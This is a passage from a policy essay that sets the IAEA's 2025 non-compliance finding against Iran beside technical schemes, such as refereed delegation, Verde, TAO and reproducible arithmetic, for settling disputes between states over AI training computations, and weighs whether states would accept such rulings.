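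Iran replied that the tanks already contained residue from earlier use, which it called normal for such a plant. In February 2024 it submitted corrected accounts for Isfahan, and the agency considered the discrepancy there settled. But the correction implied that the laboratory's records were wrong. After the agency pursued this, Iran withdrew the corrected accounts in October 2024. According to the IAEA, Iran gave no valid technical reason for rejecting the calculation.

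In March 2022, the agency told the Board that the Lavisan-Shian issue was "no longer outstanding" at that stage. By this it meant that inspectors had nothing left to pursue except questions Iran would not answer. In 2025, it stressed that the phrase did not mean "resolved".

### Varamin and Turquzabad

The IAEA assesses that Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant. Between 1999 and 2003, Iran processed uranium ore into oxide there, and possibly made laboratory quantities of the uranium fluorides produced before enrichment. The operators dismantled the plant around the end of 2003, sorted the contents by level of contamination and shipped them out in 13 containers. They classed five containers as essential, including one that held small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

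Iran refused inspectors access to Varamin in January 2020, then allowed it after Grossi negotiated an agreement in Tehran that August. The inspectors found man-made particles of natural uranium. Iran first offered an explanation in March 2022, when it told the agency that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The IAEA found no support for this in its samples or in satellite images from the period. Producing sodium sulphate would not explain the processed uranium in any case.

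The agency believes the Varamin containers ended up at Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018. Satellite images showed somebody scraping the ground from early November 2018, weeks after Netanyahu's speech. Inspectors sampled the site in February 2019 and found natural uranium particles of a kind that conversion work produces. Further analysis also found slightly depleted particles and low-enriched ones, some enriched to as much as 18%. The agency pointed out to Iran in 2020 that these resembled particles that had entered the country years earlier on imported centrifuge parts, but in 2025 it still had no assessment of where the enriched ones came from.

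Iran described Turquzabad as a scrapyard and suggested that a piece of equipment from the Isfahan plant, sold by the uranium production plant at Bandar Abbas, might have ended up there. Inspectors tested this explanation by taking samples at both plants. The agency rejected it because the uranium particles from Turquzabad lacked key impurities that are common at Bandar Abbas. It later found that some Turquzabad particles had the same uranium-236 and uranium-234 ratios as the material from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory.

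Iran's account of the containers differs from the satellite evidence. Iran insists that workers cut up every container on the site, while the IAEA believes that some were taken away intact in 2018 to a place the agency has not identified.

In April 2025 Iran showed inspectors a video of workers quickly taking a similar container apart. Satellite images did not fully support Iran's account, so the Board keeps asking where the material is now as well as where it came from.

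### Marivan

Marivan consisted of an open-air explosives range and a support area nearby. The IAEA located the range by matching the mountains in photographs of it to satellite images. It assesses that Iran carried out several explosive tests there in 2003, including four with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, the arrangement of explosives that squeezes the core of a bomb. Iran also tested blast shielding for neutron detectors on 15 April 2003, apparently to prepare for a test that would have included a neutron source. The agency does not know whether that test took place.

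Demolition of the support area began in July 2019, immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. On 17 July the agency asked Iran to stop, but the work went on until December. Inspectors got access in August 2020 and found particles of depleted uranium. Iran told them that the buildings had served a mine run by a foreign organisation, and that the bunkers on the range had sheltered bomb disposal crews. The agency answered that crews on a large outdoor range protect themselves by standing far enough away and don't need small bunkers.

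Iran attributed the particles to the foreign mining operation. In May 2023 the IAEA accepted this as a possible explanation and stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but it did not change its view of the explosive tests.

### From the report to the Board's vote

The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and possibly other places were part of what it called an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. Cyprus Mail's *Damning report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) noted that the agency had made many of these findings before, but that its conclusions were now more definitive. The IAEA also concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It did not include Marivan because it had established only that Iran planned to use nuclear material there. Grossi did not make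 this distinction in his 9 June address, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, where he applied both conclusions to Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad.

Three days later the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Congressional Research Service summarises the breach as Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the investigation. The Board told Iran to explain the particles at two sites, give the current location of the material or contaminated equipment, and provide whatever documents and access inspectors needed to check its answers.

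The resolution put off the required report to the Security Council. In a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the sponsors called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran to cooperate. According to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, diplomats said a referral would need a second resolution, as it had after the 2005 finding. Israel attacked Iran the day after the resolution passed.

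### Iran's case

Iran had answered the report before the vote. Its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated on 3 June as INFCIRC/1297, responds to the agency's assessment section by section. Iran denies that it has, or ever had, undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Iran argues that the main assessments are "entirely derived" from documents supplied by Israel, which it accuses of sabotage and of murdering Iranian scientists. It adds that Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has nuclear weapons. Iran calls the documents and photographs fabricated, and a government in Israel's position has an obvious motive to forge evidence.

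"Entirely" is wrong, because the IAEA's own inspectors collected the particles, and the calculation about the missing metal used Iran's declarations and the agency's measurements. The agency also checked some of the outside material. Inspectors who visited Marivan and Varamin compared the photographs with the terrain and buildings there. For Lavisan-Shian, the agency compared technical analyses of the uranium metal in its files with results Iran had supplied in 2003.

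Iran's objection is much stronger on the weapons work. Swipe samples cannot show the date of an explosion or what the operators of Varamin wrote about their containers. Those details must come largely from documents, and the IAEA attributes them only to "all safeguards-relevant information", a category that includes its own inspections, open sources and third parties. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the agency has the entire archive Israel took. But a reader of the IAEA's report cannot tell which conclusions would still be supported without that archive.

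Iran says the Board settled all allegations about Iran's past programme in December 2015, and that the agency should not have reopened them. Iran also says the agency had already closed the Lavisan-Shian matter in 2004.

The 2015 resolution does say what Iran claims, and the neutron and implosion work belongs to the period that Amano had already assessed. But the resolution only closed the Board's consideration of an agenda item. It did not release Iran from the duty to declare all its nuclear material, and the Board could not have considered particles that inspectors found in 2019 and 2020. Iran accepted something close to this in the joint statement of August 2020, which gave inspectors access to Marivan and Varamin. The statement referred to the 2015 resolution and recorded Iran and the IAEA's agreement that the new questions concerned only material and activities under safeguards. That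 wording supports the agency's right to ask about uranium more than it supports a new account of explosive tests.

Iran also complains that the report covers four sites although only two remained outstanding. The agency had little choice, because the Board had asked it to assess "past and present outstanding issues".

Iran says it first read several of the allegations in the IAEA's report, including those about the neutron sources, the uranium hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin, the "structured" programme, and the match between particles from Turquzabad and the laboratory.

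The agency only partly answers this. It had sent Iran questions about all four sites in 2019 and its assessment of Lavisan-Shian in January 2022. Iran also denies that it received detailed information with the questions, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint in 2022 that the agency's photographs of Marivan were fabricated. But the 2022 assessment, as the agency later described it, covered the drilling and chemical processing of uranium metal, and the agency presented the neutron sources in 2025 as a later finding. The IAEA conceded in a footnote that it had told Iran about the matching particles only recently and that Iran might need more time to reply. Iran says it had received nothing, and the public documents do not show which is true.

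Iran had only twelve days between the report and the vote to answer new technical claims about events in 2003. The Board could reach its finding without those claims, since Iran had known about the Turquzabad particles for almost six years and the Varamin particles for more than four. Still, an inspectorate that wants the accused state to accept its conclusions would do better to show it the evidence first.

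Iran first raised sabotage with the agency in March 2022, after it had, by its own account, exhausted every other explanation. At a meeting in Tehran on 28 May 2025, it alleged that a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, had worked with citizens of at least three named countries to plant the contamination at Varamin and Turquzabad. To support this, it presented official documents in Persian, Western media reports and the printed text of two emails.

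The IAEA was not persuaded, and asked about the unusual number of security cameras its inspectors had noticed on a warehouse at Turquzabad in February 2019. Iran replied that somebody had installed them after Netanyahu's speech, so they could not have recorded any earlier sabotage. The agency says that open sources, including photographs in Iranian media, show the cameras already in place. Iran denies that such photographs exist and says it was never shown any. The agency could settle this small dispute by publishing a dated photograph, but the report does not include one.

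Sabotage would also have to account for more than the presence of uranium. The contamination at Turquzabad was so heavy and widespread that the agency concluded nuclear material had been there. Some particles matched uranium that had been under IAEA seal since 2003, so a saboteur would have needed uranium from the same unusual source. The agency's case on Varamin does not depend on samples alone. Israel has run covert operations in Iran, which makes the accusation less far-fetched than it would be elsewhere, but Iran has offered no evidence that anyone planted these particles.

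Iran's innocent explanations for the demolitions are also weak. It attributes the clearance of Lavisan-Shian to a municipal road project, the scraping at Turquzabad to a landlord's request and the demolition at Marivan to scrap collectors. Each explanation is possible on its own, but it is harder to believe that all three events happened by chance at places the agency was investigating or would later investigate.

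Iran points out that the IAEA has never reported a diversion of nuclear material to weapons. It also cites the agency's conclusion for 2024 that the declared nuclear material in 31 states, including Iran, remained in peaceful activities.

Both statements are correct, but neither rebuts the charge. The dispute is about undeclared material, and the 2024 conclusion covers only what Iran declared. The Board also did not need proof of diversion to find a breach.

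Iran is right, however, that many people read more into the report than it contains. The IAEA did not claim that Iran had built a nuclear weapon or was building one in 2025. It wrote that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared programme of the earlier kind. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* adds that American intelligence findings supported that assessment. The agency also did not claim to know what became of the missing material, which Iran may have used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside safeguards. It concluded that, until Iran resolved these questions, it could not provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

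### Which objections concern facts, method or authority

Sabotage, sodium sulphate, the fate of the containers and the missing metal are all questions of fact. The finding on the missing metal comes closer than anything else in either dispute to the kind of ruling an AI referee would make. Inspectors calculated the difference between the declared quantity and what they measured. Iran accepted one part of the result while it looked harmless, then withdrew its acceptance when the consequences for its older declarations became clear. One case cannot prove it, but this suggests that a government may contest arithmetic as readily as witness statements.

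Iran's complaints about Israeli documents, undisclosed evidence and late notice concern method, and they have some merit. Iran also has some reason to be angry at a short passage accusing it of collecting highly confidential IAEA documents, since the agency claimed conclusive evidence but did not set it out. *Iran response to IAEA Board report* (2025), a commentary by a long-standing member of the agency's safeguards staff, rejects the charge that Western pressure politicised the safeguards department, but concedes that some of Iran's points "ring true". The agency's record is also evidence against simple bias. In 2023 it accepted Iran's explanation for the particles at Marivan and resolved its questions about particles at the Fordow enrichment plant that contained up to 83.7% uranium-235.

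Iran disputes the IAEA's authority, arguing that it is a technical body and not a court. It says the agency exceeded its mandate by reopening matters the Board had closed and by expressing concern about enrichment to 60%. Iran argues that no safeguards rule forbids such enrichment, and the agency concedes that it is not in itself prohibited. The two also disagree about modified Code 3.1, which requires states to give the agency design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Iran calls its compliance voluntary and suspended it in 2021. The agency replies that Iran accepted the rule in 2003 and cannot change it alone. But the agency's own legal adviser said in 2009 that it was "difficult to conclude" that withholding such information was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement.

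These arguments concern how far the agency's powers extend. Russia's ambassador said that the OPCW's investigators did not exist for his government, but Iran has never said anything comparable about the IAEA. It remained a member, cited the safeguards agreement article by article and quoted the agency's findings whenever they helped its case. It still would not give the answers the Board demanded, and in a June 2026 letter it told the agency there was "no reason" to keep examining the sites. That September the IAEA reported that it had resolved its questions about secret nuclear work in Syria under the Assads but had made no progress in Iran (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Syria's new government had promised inspectors immediate and unrestricted access the year before.

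## How a referee would settle a disputed training step

The dispute game comes from research on cloud computing, not from arms control. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) considered a customer with a weak computer who pays several companies to run a program that the customer cannot check alone. Their method, refereed delegation, guarantees the customer the right answer if at least one company is honest. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers.

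*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes the two-party version, which halves the disputed stretch of computation in each round. The fingerprints cover the full contents of the computer's memory and registers, and the search ends at a single instruction. One party then hands over the few memory values that the instruction touched, with proof that they belong to the machine state both parties accept, and the referee carries out the instruction. Several blockchain projects already use this procedure for computations too large for their networks to repeat.

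### From a training run to one operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), most of them at the company Gensyn AI, adapted refereed delegation to AI training in *Verde*. The original procedure suits training poorly because the state of a large model takes up many gigabytes and a great many small processors work on it at once. Verde therefore searches first through training steps, then through the many operators that make up one step. An operator is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices, and the operators in a step pass their results to one another.

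Everyone begins with the same specification, which covers the model's structure, its initial weights, the training data and settings such as the batch size. Each party trains the model separately and fingerprints its checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, the referee compares the two lists of fingerprints to find the last checkpoint on which the parties agree. The parties then rerun the training between that checkpoint and the next, saving checkpoints more often, until the referee finds the first step where they started with the same weights and ended with different ones.

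For that step, each party writes a record of every operator. The record names the calculation and the operators that supplied its inputs, and contains fingerprints of all the arrays of numbers that went in and came out. Verde derives the checkpoint's fingerprint from these records by building a Merkle tree. It fingerprints each record, then fingerprints the results in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains. The tree prevents a party from committing to one computation in the first search and presenting another in the second. It also lets a party prove that an array belongs to a checkpoint without sending the rest. In a tree with a million entries, such a proof takes about twenty fingerprints.

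The referee finds the first record on which the parties differ. If they describe different operations, it checks them against the agreed structure of the model. If they claim different inputs, only an honest party can prove that its input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation whose output both accept. The referee has to do arithmetic only when the parties agree on the operation and its inputs but claim different outputs. It then obtains the inputs, repeats the operation and rules against whoever committed to the wrong output.

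Arun and colleagues guarantee that an honest party's result always wins. "Honest" means only that the party did the specified computation and reported it correctly, so a government whose faulty chips produced a wrong result would count as dishonest even if it acted in good faith. If both parties are dishonest, the referee still exposes one of them but accepts the other's wrong result. A ruling against one state therefore doesn't prove that its opponent computed the run correctly.

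Rivalry makes this failure less likely. Hostile states have little reason to agree on a false result, and each is most likely to win the dispute if it computes correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose a run has 2^20 training steps, or about a million, and uses 10^26 arithmetic operations. Halving finds the disputed step in 20 rounds. If that step contains 4,096 (2^12) operators, another 12 rounds find the disputed operator. Suppose that operator multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the operator uses 2 × 4,096³, or about 1.4 × 10^11, operations. That is roughly one part in 700 trillion of the whole run, and an ordinary laptop could do it in seconds.

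These numbers make the method look slightly better than it is. A step in this run would use about 10^20 operations, so its 4,096 operators would average 2 × 10^16 each. Real operators can be this large because they process a huge batch of data at once. Arun and colleagues allow for this by letting the parties split an operator into smaller ones and continue the search. Here, splitting an average operator into pieces of 1.4 × 10^11 operations would add about 18 rounds and keep the referee's final calculation just as small.

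In Verde, the parties save a fixed number of checkpoints, *N*, and send all *N* fingerprints at once instead of halving. Halving works best if a fingerprint is ready for every step, but fingerprinting a large model is slow. A model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds per checkpoint on an Apple M3 chip. After the referee finds the stretch where the fingerprints diverge, the parties rerun it and save another *N* checkpoints. With *N* = 20, five rounds are enough for a million steps, because 20^5 is 3.2 million. In the second search, the parties send the fingerprints of all the operators together, since 4,096 fingerprints of 32 bytes each come to only about 130 kilobytes.

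Reruns account for most of the computation in a dispute. Each party repeats 1/*N* of the run, then 1/*N*², and so on, which adds up to 1/(*N* − 1) of the run. That is 5.3% for *N* = 20 and 1.0% for *N* = 100, but a larger *N* means storing more checkpoints, and a hundred checkpoints of the 8-billion-weight model fill a few terabytes. If the run in the example took 100 days, a dispute with *N* = 20 would occupy each party's data centre for about five more days.

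### Why two honest machines can disagree

The procedure works only if honest parties get exactly the same numbers, and by default they often don't. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format common in AI. Adding 65,504 to −65,504 and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer adds 1 to −65,504 first, it rounds the result back to −65,504, because the format cannot represent −65,503, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

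AI chips split long sums among many small processors and combine the partial sums in an order that depends on the chip's design. Badash and colleagues report that the same small multiplication gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. Software also affects the order. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that even a driver update can change the exact bits an unchanged program produces.

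This would prevent the referee from fairly settling a dispute between states that used different chips. The search would find the first operation that the two chips rounded differently, and the referee would rule against at least one state even if neither had cheated. These small differences also grow. Yang and colleagues cite research in which training runs that differed only in tiny effects of this kind produced meaningfully different models.

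Arun and colleagues solve the problem with RepOps, a software library that makes every chip add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip work on many entries at once but adds up each entry from the first term to the last. With RepOps, training a model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, a chip with less memory. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and training on a single chip, whereas the runs that an agreement would cover use thousands of chips and often shorter number formats.

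Developers have since found their own reasons to want repeatable training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes software that produces identical bits from run to run with "minimal performance overhead". The developers wrote it partly because repeatable runs are easier to debug. In one part of training, processors would normally add their results to a shared total in order of arrival. DeepSeek gave each processor its own subtotal, then added the subtotals in a fixed order. This makes a run repeatable on DeepSeek's own system, but a different kind of chip could still produce different numbers.

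For the referee's side of the problem, Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, which imitates NVIDIA's matrix hardware on an ordinary processor. They fed the chips chosen numbers to find the order in which each design adds, how many digits it keeps and where it rounds. Hawkeye matched the chips bit for bit in 100,000 random small multiplications and in multiplications of matrices 4,096 wide, the size in the worked example. Yang and colleagues did something similar for NVIDIA's closed software library, and their version of its matrix multiplication gave identical bits on three recent chips.

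With tools like these, a state could train at full speed on NVIDIA chips and tell the referee which type it had used. But Hawkeye does not yet cover other manufacturers' chips, training across many chips, or attention, the operation language models use to relate words to one another. A dispute between the United States and China could easily involve Huawei chips, on which DeepSeek has tested part of its software.

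### Tolerances instead of exact matches

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows for differences between chips' results and tests whether a difference is too large to be rounding. Its dispute game also narrows a disagreement to one operator, which took 11 to 13 rounds of halving in models with 1,000 to 5,000 operators. The game then applies one of two tests.

The referee first checks the disputed result against a mathematical limit on the rounding error that the operator could produce, and a result outside the limit loses the dispute. In the worst case, the error in a sum of *n* numbers grows roughly in proportion to *n*. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, so Yao and colleagues prefer a limit that grows with 4√*n* and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, this limit is about sixteen times tighter than the worst case.

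A false result can still fall inside the limit, because the differences between real chips are far smaller than the limit, typically by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in language models. The second test therefore uses thresholds measured in advance. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of NVIDIA chip, recorded the largest differences for each operation and tripled them. If the first test is inconclusive, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the result is within these thresholds.

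They also attacked their own system by adding tiny errors throughout a model to change its answer. On a language model with 8 billion weights, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded when the errors stayed within the mathematical limit, but none succeeded when they stayed within the measured thresholds. Honest runs on a thousand inputs raised no false alarms.

Tolerances would suit rivals with different chips, but close cases depend on a committee with an honest majority, so governments would fight over who sits on it. Exact arithmetic avoids this problem. Yao and colleagues tested single passes through finished models, not training. In training, each step builds on the last, so a tolerated error could grow over a million steps. To limit this, the parties would have to restart each comparison from a checkpoint that both accept, instead of comparing two runs that have drifted apart.

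### The need for a second party

Both Verde and TAO assume that someone else has run the same computation with the same weights and data. The referee compares two accounts of a run, so it cannot begin with only one.

A customer who buys computing can easily get a second account of the result, because it supplies the program and its inputs, is willing to share them with the companies it hires, and can pay two companies instead of one. Neither company needs to care what the model is for. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, an earlier version of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's work, explains that the move to cloud computing created the need for such checks. Arun and colleagues put the total cost, including reproducible arithmetic, at less than ten times that of the run itself.

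In a dispute between rival states, the state that trained the model holds the data, code and weights and wants to keep them secret. Its rival has not run the computation, so it has no competing result for, say, step 600,000. To produce one by the method in *Verde*, the rival would need all the inputs and enough chips for another 10^26 operations. It would then have its own copy of the model, even though the agreement was meant to limit powerful AI.

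Proposals for international agreements therefore have a verifier repeat only parts of the run, starting from the trainer's own checkpoints. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that all sides trust not to leak what it processes, and call this "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest small clusters of chips that the parties secure together, but list building them as an unsolved problem. If the verifier's result for any part differed from the trainer's, the two could become the parties in a dispute game.

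Such sampling detects widespread cheating well but isolated cheating poorly. If the verifier repeats each step with probability *p*, the chance that it misses all of *k* false steps is (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, the verifier misses a single false step 99% of the time. It misses all of a hundred false steps about 37% of the time, and all of five hundred less than 1% of the time.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system along these lines, in which software records a fingerprint of every update and replays a random selection. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. They wanted to make published machine learning results easier to trust, and the fast version assumes that the trainer cannot reverse-engineer or forge deliberately obscured software. That assumption may be reasonable for a researcher submitting a paper, but it is much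 less so for a state with an intelligence service.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a second party. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes zero-knowledge systems, which let a trainer prove a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The trainer can prove that it carried out each update on the committed weights and data, and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. But when Arun and colleagues wrote, a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself, which would mean 10^30 operations for the run in the example. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs less than a second per update, but the model has only 10 million weights.

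### What the ruling establishes

If a dispute did reach the final calculation, the referee would identify one operation by its position in the agreed model and the fingerprints of its inputs, and state the fingerprint of the output that operation gives under the agreed rounding rules. The referee would also state that one party had committed to a different output.

The ruling would show that the inputs had not changed since the state committed to them, but not that they came from the declared kind of training data, because a fingerprint does not describe the data. The search stops at the first disagreement, so the ruling would not cover any later steps, although all of them build on the wrong number. Nor would it cover computing that the state never declared. For that, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate system that records all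 traffic in and out of a data centre.

Some rulings would establish even less. If the parties disagree about the model's structure or the source of an input, the referee would find only that one party's records contradict the specification or that party's earlier commitments, without doing any arithmetic.

A party can also lose by default. Under *TAO*'s rules, whoever misses a deadline loses the round, and an agreement between states would need a similar rule to stop the weaker side from stalling forever. Syria kept the OPCW's investigators out of Douma, and Iran left many of the IAEA's questions unanswered. A state that expected to lose a dispute over training could likewise stop replying before the search reached the false operation. The referee would then rule against it for missing a deadline, and would have no calculation to show anyone who doubted the result.

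## Four views of what the precedents imply for an AI referee

Suppose the dispute game works and the referee correctly rules against one of two rival states. The OPCW and IAEA disputes support four views of what would happen next. The closest published statements of these views come from work on chip controls, arms control and the nuclear analogy. Applying them to a referee that recomputes training steps is an inference.

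### The cost of losing decides the response

The most pessimistic view is that a government will reject a ruling that would harm its interests too much, however good the proof. International inspectorates depend on the consent of states, which choose whether to join, issue the visas, decide which questions to answer and can leave. A finding therefore changes what a state does only if defiance would harm it more than compliance, and more accurate calculations don't change the consequences of either choice.

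Ansari (2026) comes close to this view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. The IAEA works with its members' consent and cannot enforce anything on its own, and Ansari expects that "any 'IAEA for AI' would face similar constraints". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists the agency's trouble with enforcement among the usual criticisms of copying it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*: "Governance without enforcement is ignored".

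AI could make the problem worse, because a government may believe that its most powerful model will decide its military position. North Korea made a similar judgment about nuclear weapons. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep developing them, and the sanctions that followed did not stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges this as a warning for its own plan.

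The weakness of this view is that "too high" can explain any outcome, because what a state stood to lose from a ruling is inferred from whether it accepted the ruling. A narrower version is easier to test, namely that a state would respond in the same way to an exact ruling and a debatable one if it stood to lose the same amount from each. The premise is also disputed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies to critics that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for non-compliance.

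If the bleak view is right, one response is to rely less on rulings. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips with built-in limits that stop a training run when it reaches a set number of operations. A state would then have no finding to reject, although it would have to accept the chips.

### An exact calculation leaves less to attack

Russia and Syria challenged witnesses, outside samples and the investigators' overall judgment, and Iran challenged documents that came from Israel. A more hopeful view is that a referee that multiplies two matrices needs no such evidence or judgment. This view draws on the record of the two disputes and on computer science research into refereed delegation, which covers what a referee can prove but not how governments react.

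Technical work on verification partly supports this view. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why two computers might get different outputs from the same finished model, and suggest a fairly simple fix for each. For example, converting the model's weights to whole numbers removes most of the rounding problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. They conclude that exact replication needs no major research. However, their analysis covers running a finished model, and training one reproducibly is harder.

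If the referee can get exact results, the state it rules against has to dispute a multiplication that any third country could repeat with the same inputs. That state could still blame a faulty chip, sometimes correctly. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, 100,000 chips running for 100 days (240 million chip-hours) would produce about seven errors.

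Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that AI has any equivalent of the measurements behind nuclear treaties. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside, so experts developed a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons they gave off. Other experts can check such a physical measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable method can detect an AI system's "potential harmful outcomes before they manifest". Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but they judge that it has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

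Fujimoto and Benz argue about what a model will do, whereas the referee would check whether a state computed a step as it claimed. Recomputing a step is more like using the neutron detector than like interpretability, since recomputation and the detector both give a narrow answer that a second expert can confirm. So Fujimoto and Benz don't refute the hopeful view, but they do show how little an exact ruling might settle. A rival worries about what the finished model can do. The losing state could admit that it got step 600,000 wrong and still insist that the model is harmless, and no recomputation would prove otherwise. Baker and colleagues similarly concede that verifying compliance with a technical rule leaves open whether the rule deals with the danger.

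The contrast with nuclear inspection is also less sharp than it looks, because even when the IAEA had physical measurements of uranium in Iran, Iran contested what they meant.

### Control of the referee decides the response

Syria admitted the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission but not the Investigation and Identification Team, whose mandate it had never accepted. Iran has stayed in the IAEA and argues about the limits of the agency's powers. These cases suggest that states object most to bodies whose powers they never agreed to. If so, rival states might object less to an AI referee whose powers they had both negotiated.

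In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear fission and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude that a rival won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

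Ansari applies the same reasoning to hardware, arguing that designs that let a single state or organisation do the enforcing "will be rejected by the international community regardless of their technical merit". Ansari's main concern is technology such as remote switches that disable chips. A referee that only repeats calculations would have far less power, but China would still want to know who wrote its software and made its processors, and the United States would ask the same about a Chinese referee.

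Shared control is the obvious remedy. Ansari cites a proposal by Petrie and colleagues that would require all or most of a chosen group of governments to approve certain training runs, although nobody has worked out a detailed design. If only two rivals share control, a majority means both of them, so either can block a decision it dislikes.

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. On that account, states consent to a body when its work already suits them, and their consent may last only as long as that interest does. That would make this view hard to separate from the one about cost.

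### The loser's agreement is the wrong test

A finding can be useful even if the accused state never accepts it. Scher and Thiergart define a verification mechanism as something that should make the side doing the checking more confident that the other side is keeping to the agreement. By that definition, verification can succeed without the accused state's acceptance. Other governments have to decide whether to keep limiting their own training, whether to sell the accused state chips and whether to support sanctions, and they can base those decisions on a ruling that the accused state calls a lie.

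Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would set standards for the largest training runs and monitor compliance. A separate agreement would bar states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulatory systems. Exporting countries would impose this penalty and would not need the importer's agreement. Belfield thinks chips suit this approach because so few companies make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment that the nuclear export-control group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

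Restricting chip exports would be a lopsided penalty in a dispute between the United States and China. The United States and its allies dominate advanced chipmaking, so the penalty would do little harm to the United States if a referee ruled against it. Ansari notes that the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, without a referee's ruling. China has already borne part of the penalty and has responded by investing heavily in its own chip industry.

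The ruling would also need an undecided audience. The accusing state presumably believes its own accusation, so it would learn something from a ruling mainly if it had been wrong. Third countries are more likely to be undecided, and they would learn most from a calculation they could repeat.

### What AI proposals borrow from the OPCW and the IAEA

Baker and colleagues built their framework for checking AI data centres around the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. Ansari recommends the IAEA's standard of tamper evidence, under which a state may be able to interfere with monitored equipment, but not without leaving traces. Ansari also describes how other researchers use the OPCW as a model, citing its inspections of suspected sites and its ranking of chemicals by risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues name both the IAEA and the OPCW as inspirations. Belfield borrows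 the IAEA's double role of policing a technology while also promoting it and sharing its benefits.

These borrowed parts mostly help detect a violation. Responding to a state that rejects the result is a separate problem, and Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement outside the scope of their work. Baker and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem in two places.

One proposal is to respond to ambiguous evidence with increasingly severe steps. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site or workload more closely, and then request more intrusive access. In extreme cases, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. The states enforcing the agreement could also apply partial penalties, so that nobody gains from a string of doubtful cases.

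Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a state that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or making the refusal itself a violation. This would deal with a government that stops replying halfway through a dispute game. But a government could cooperate to the end, lose, and then call the referee a fraud. Neither suggestion fits that case, because the evidence would be clear and the state would have followed the procedure.

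### How the 2025 draft treaty handles a refused ruling

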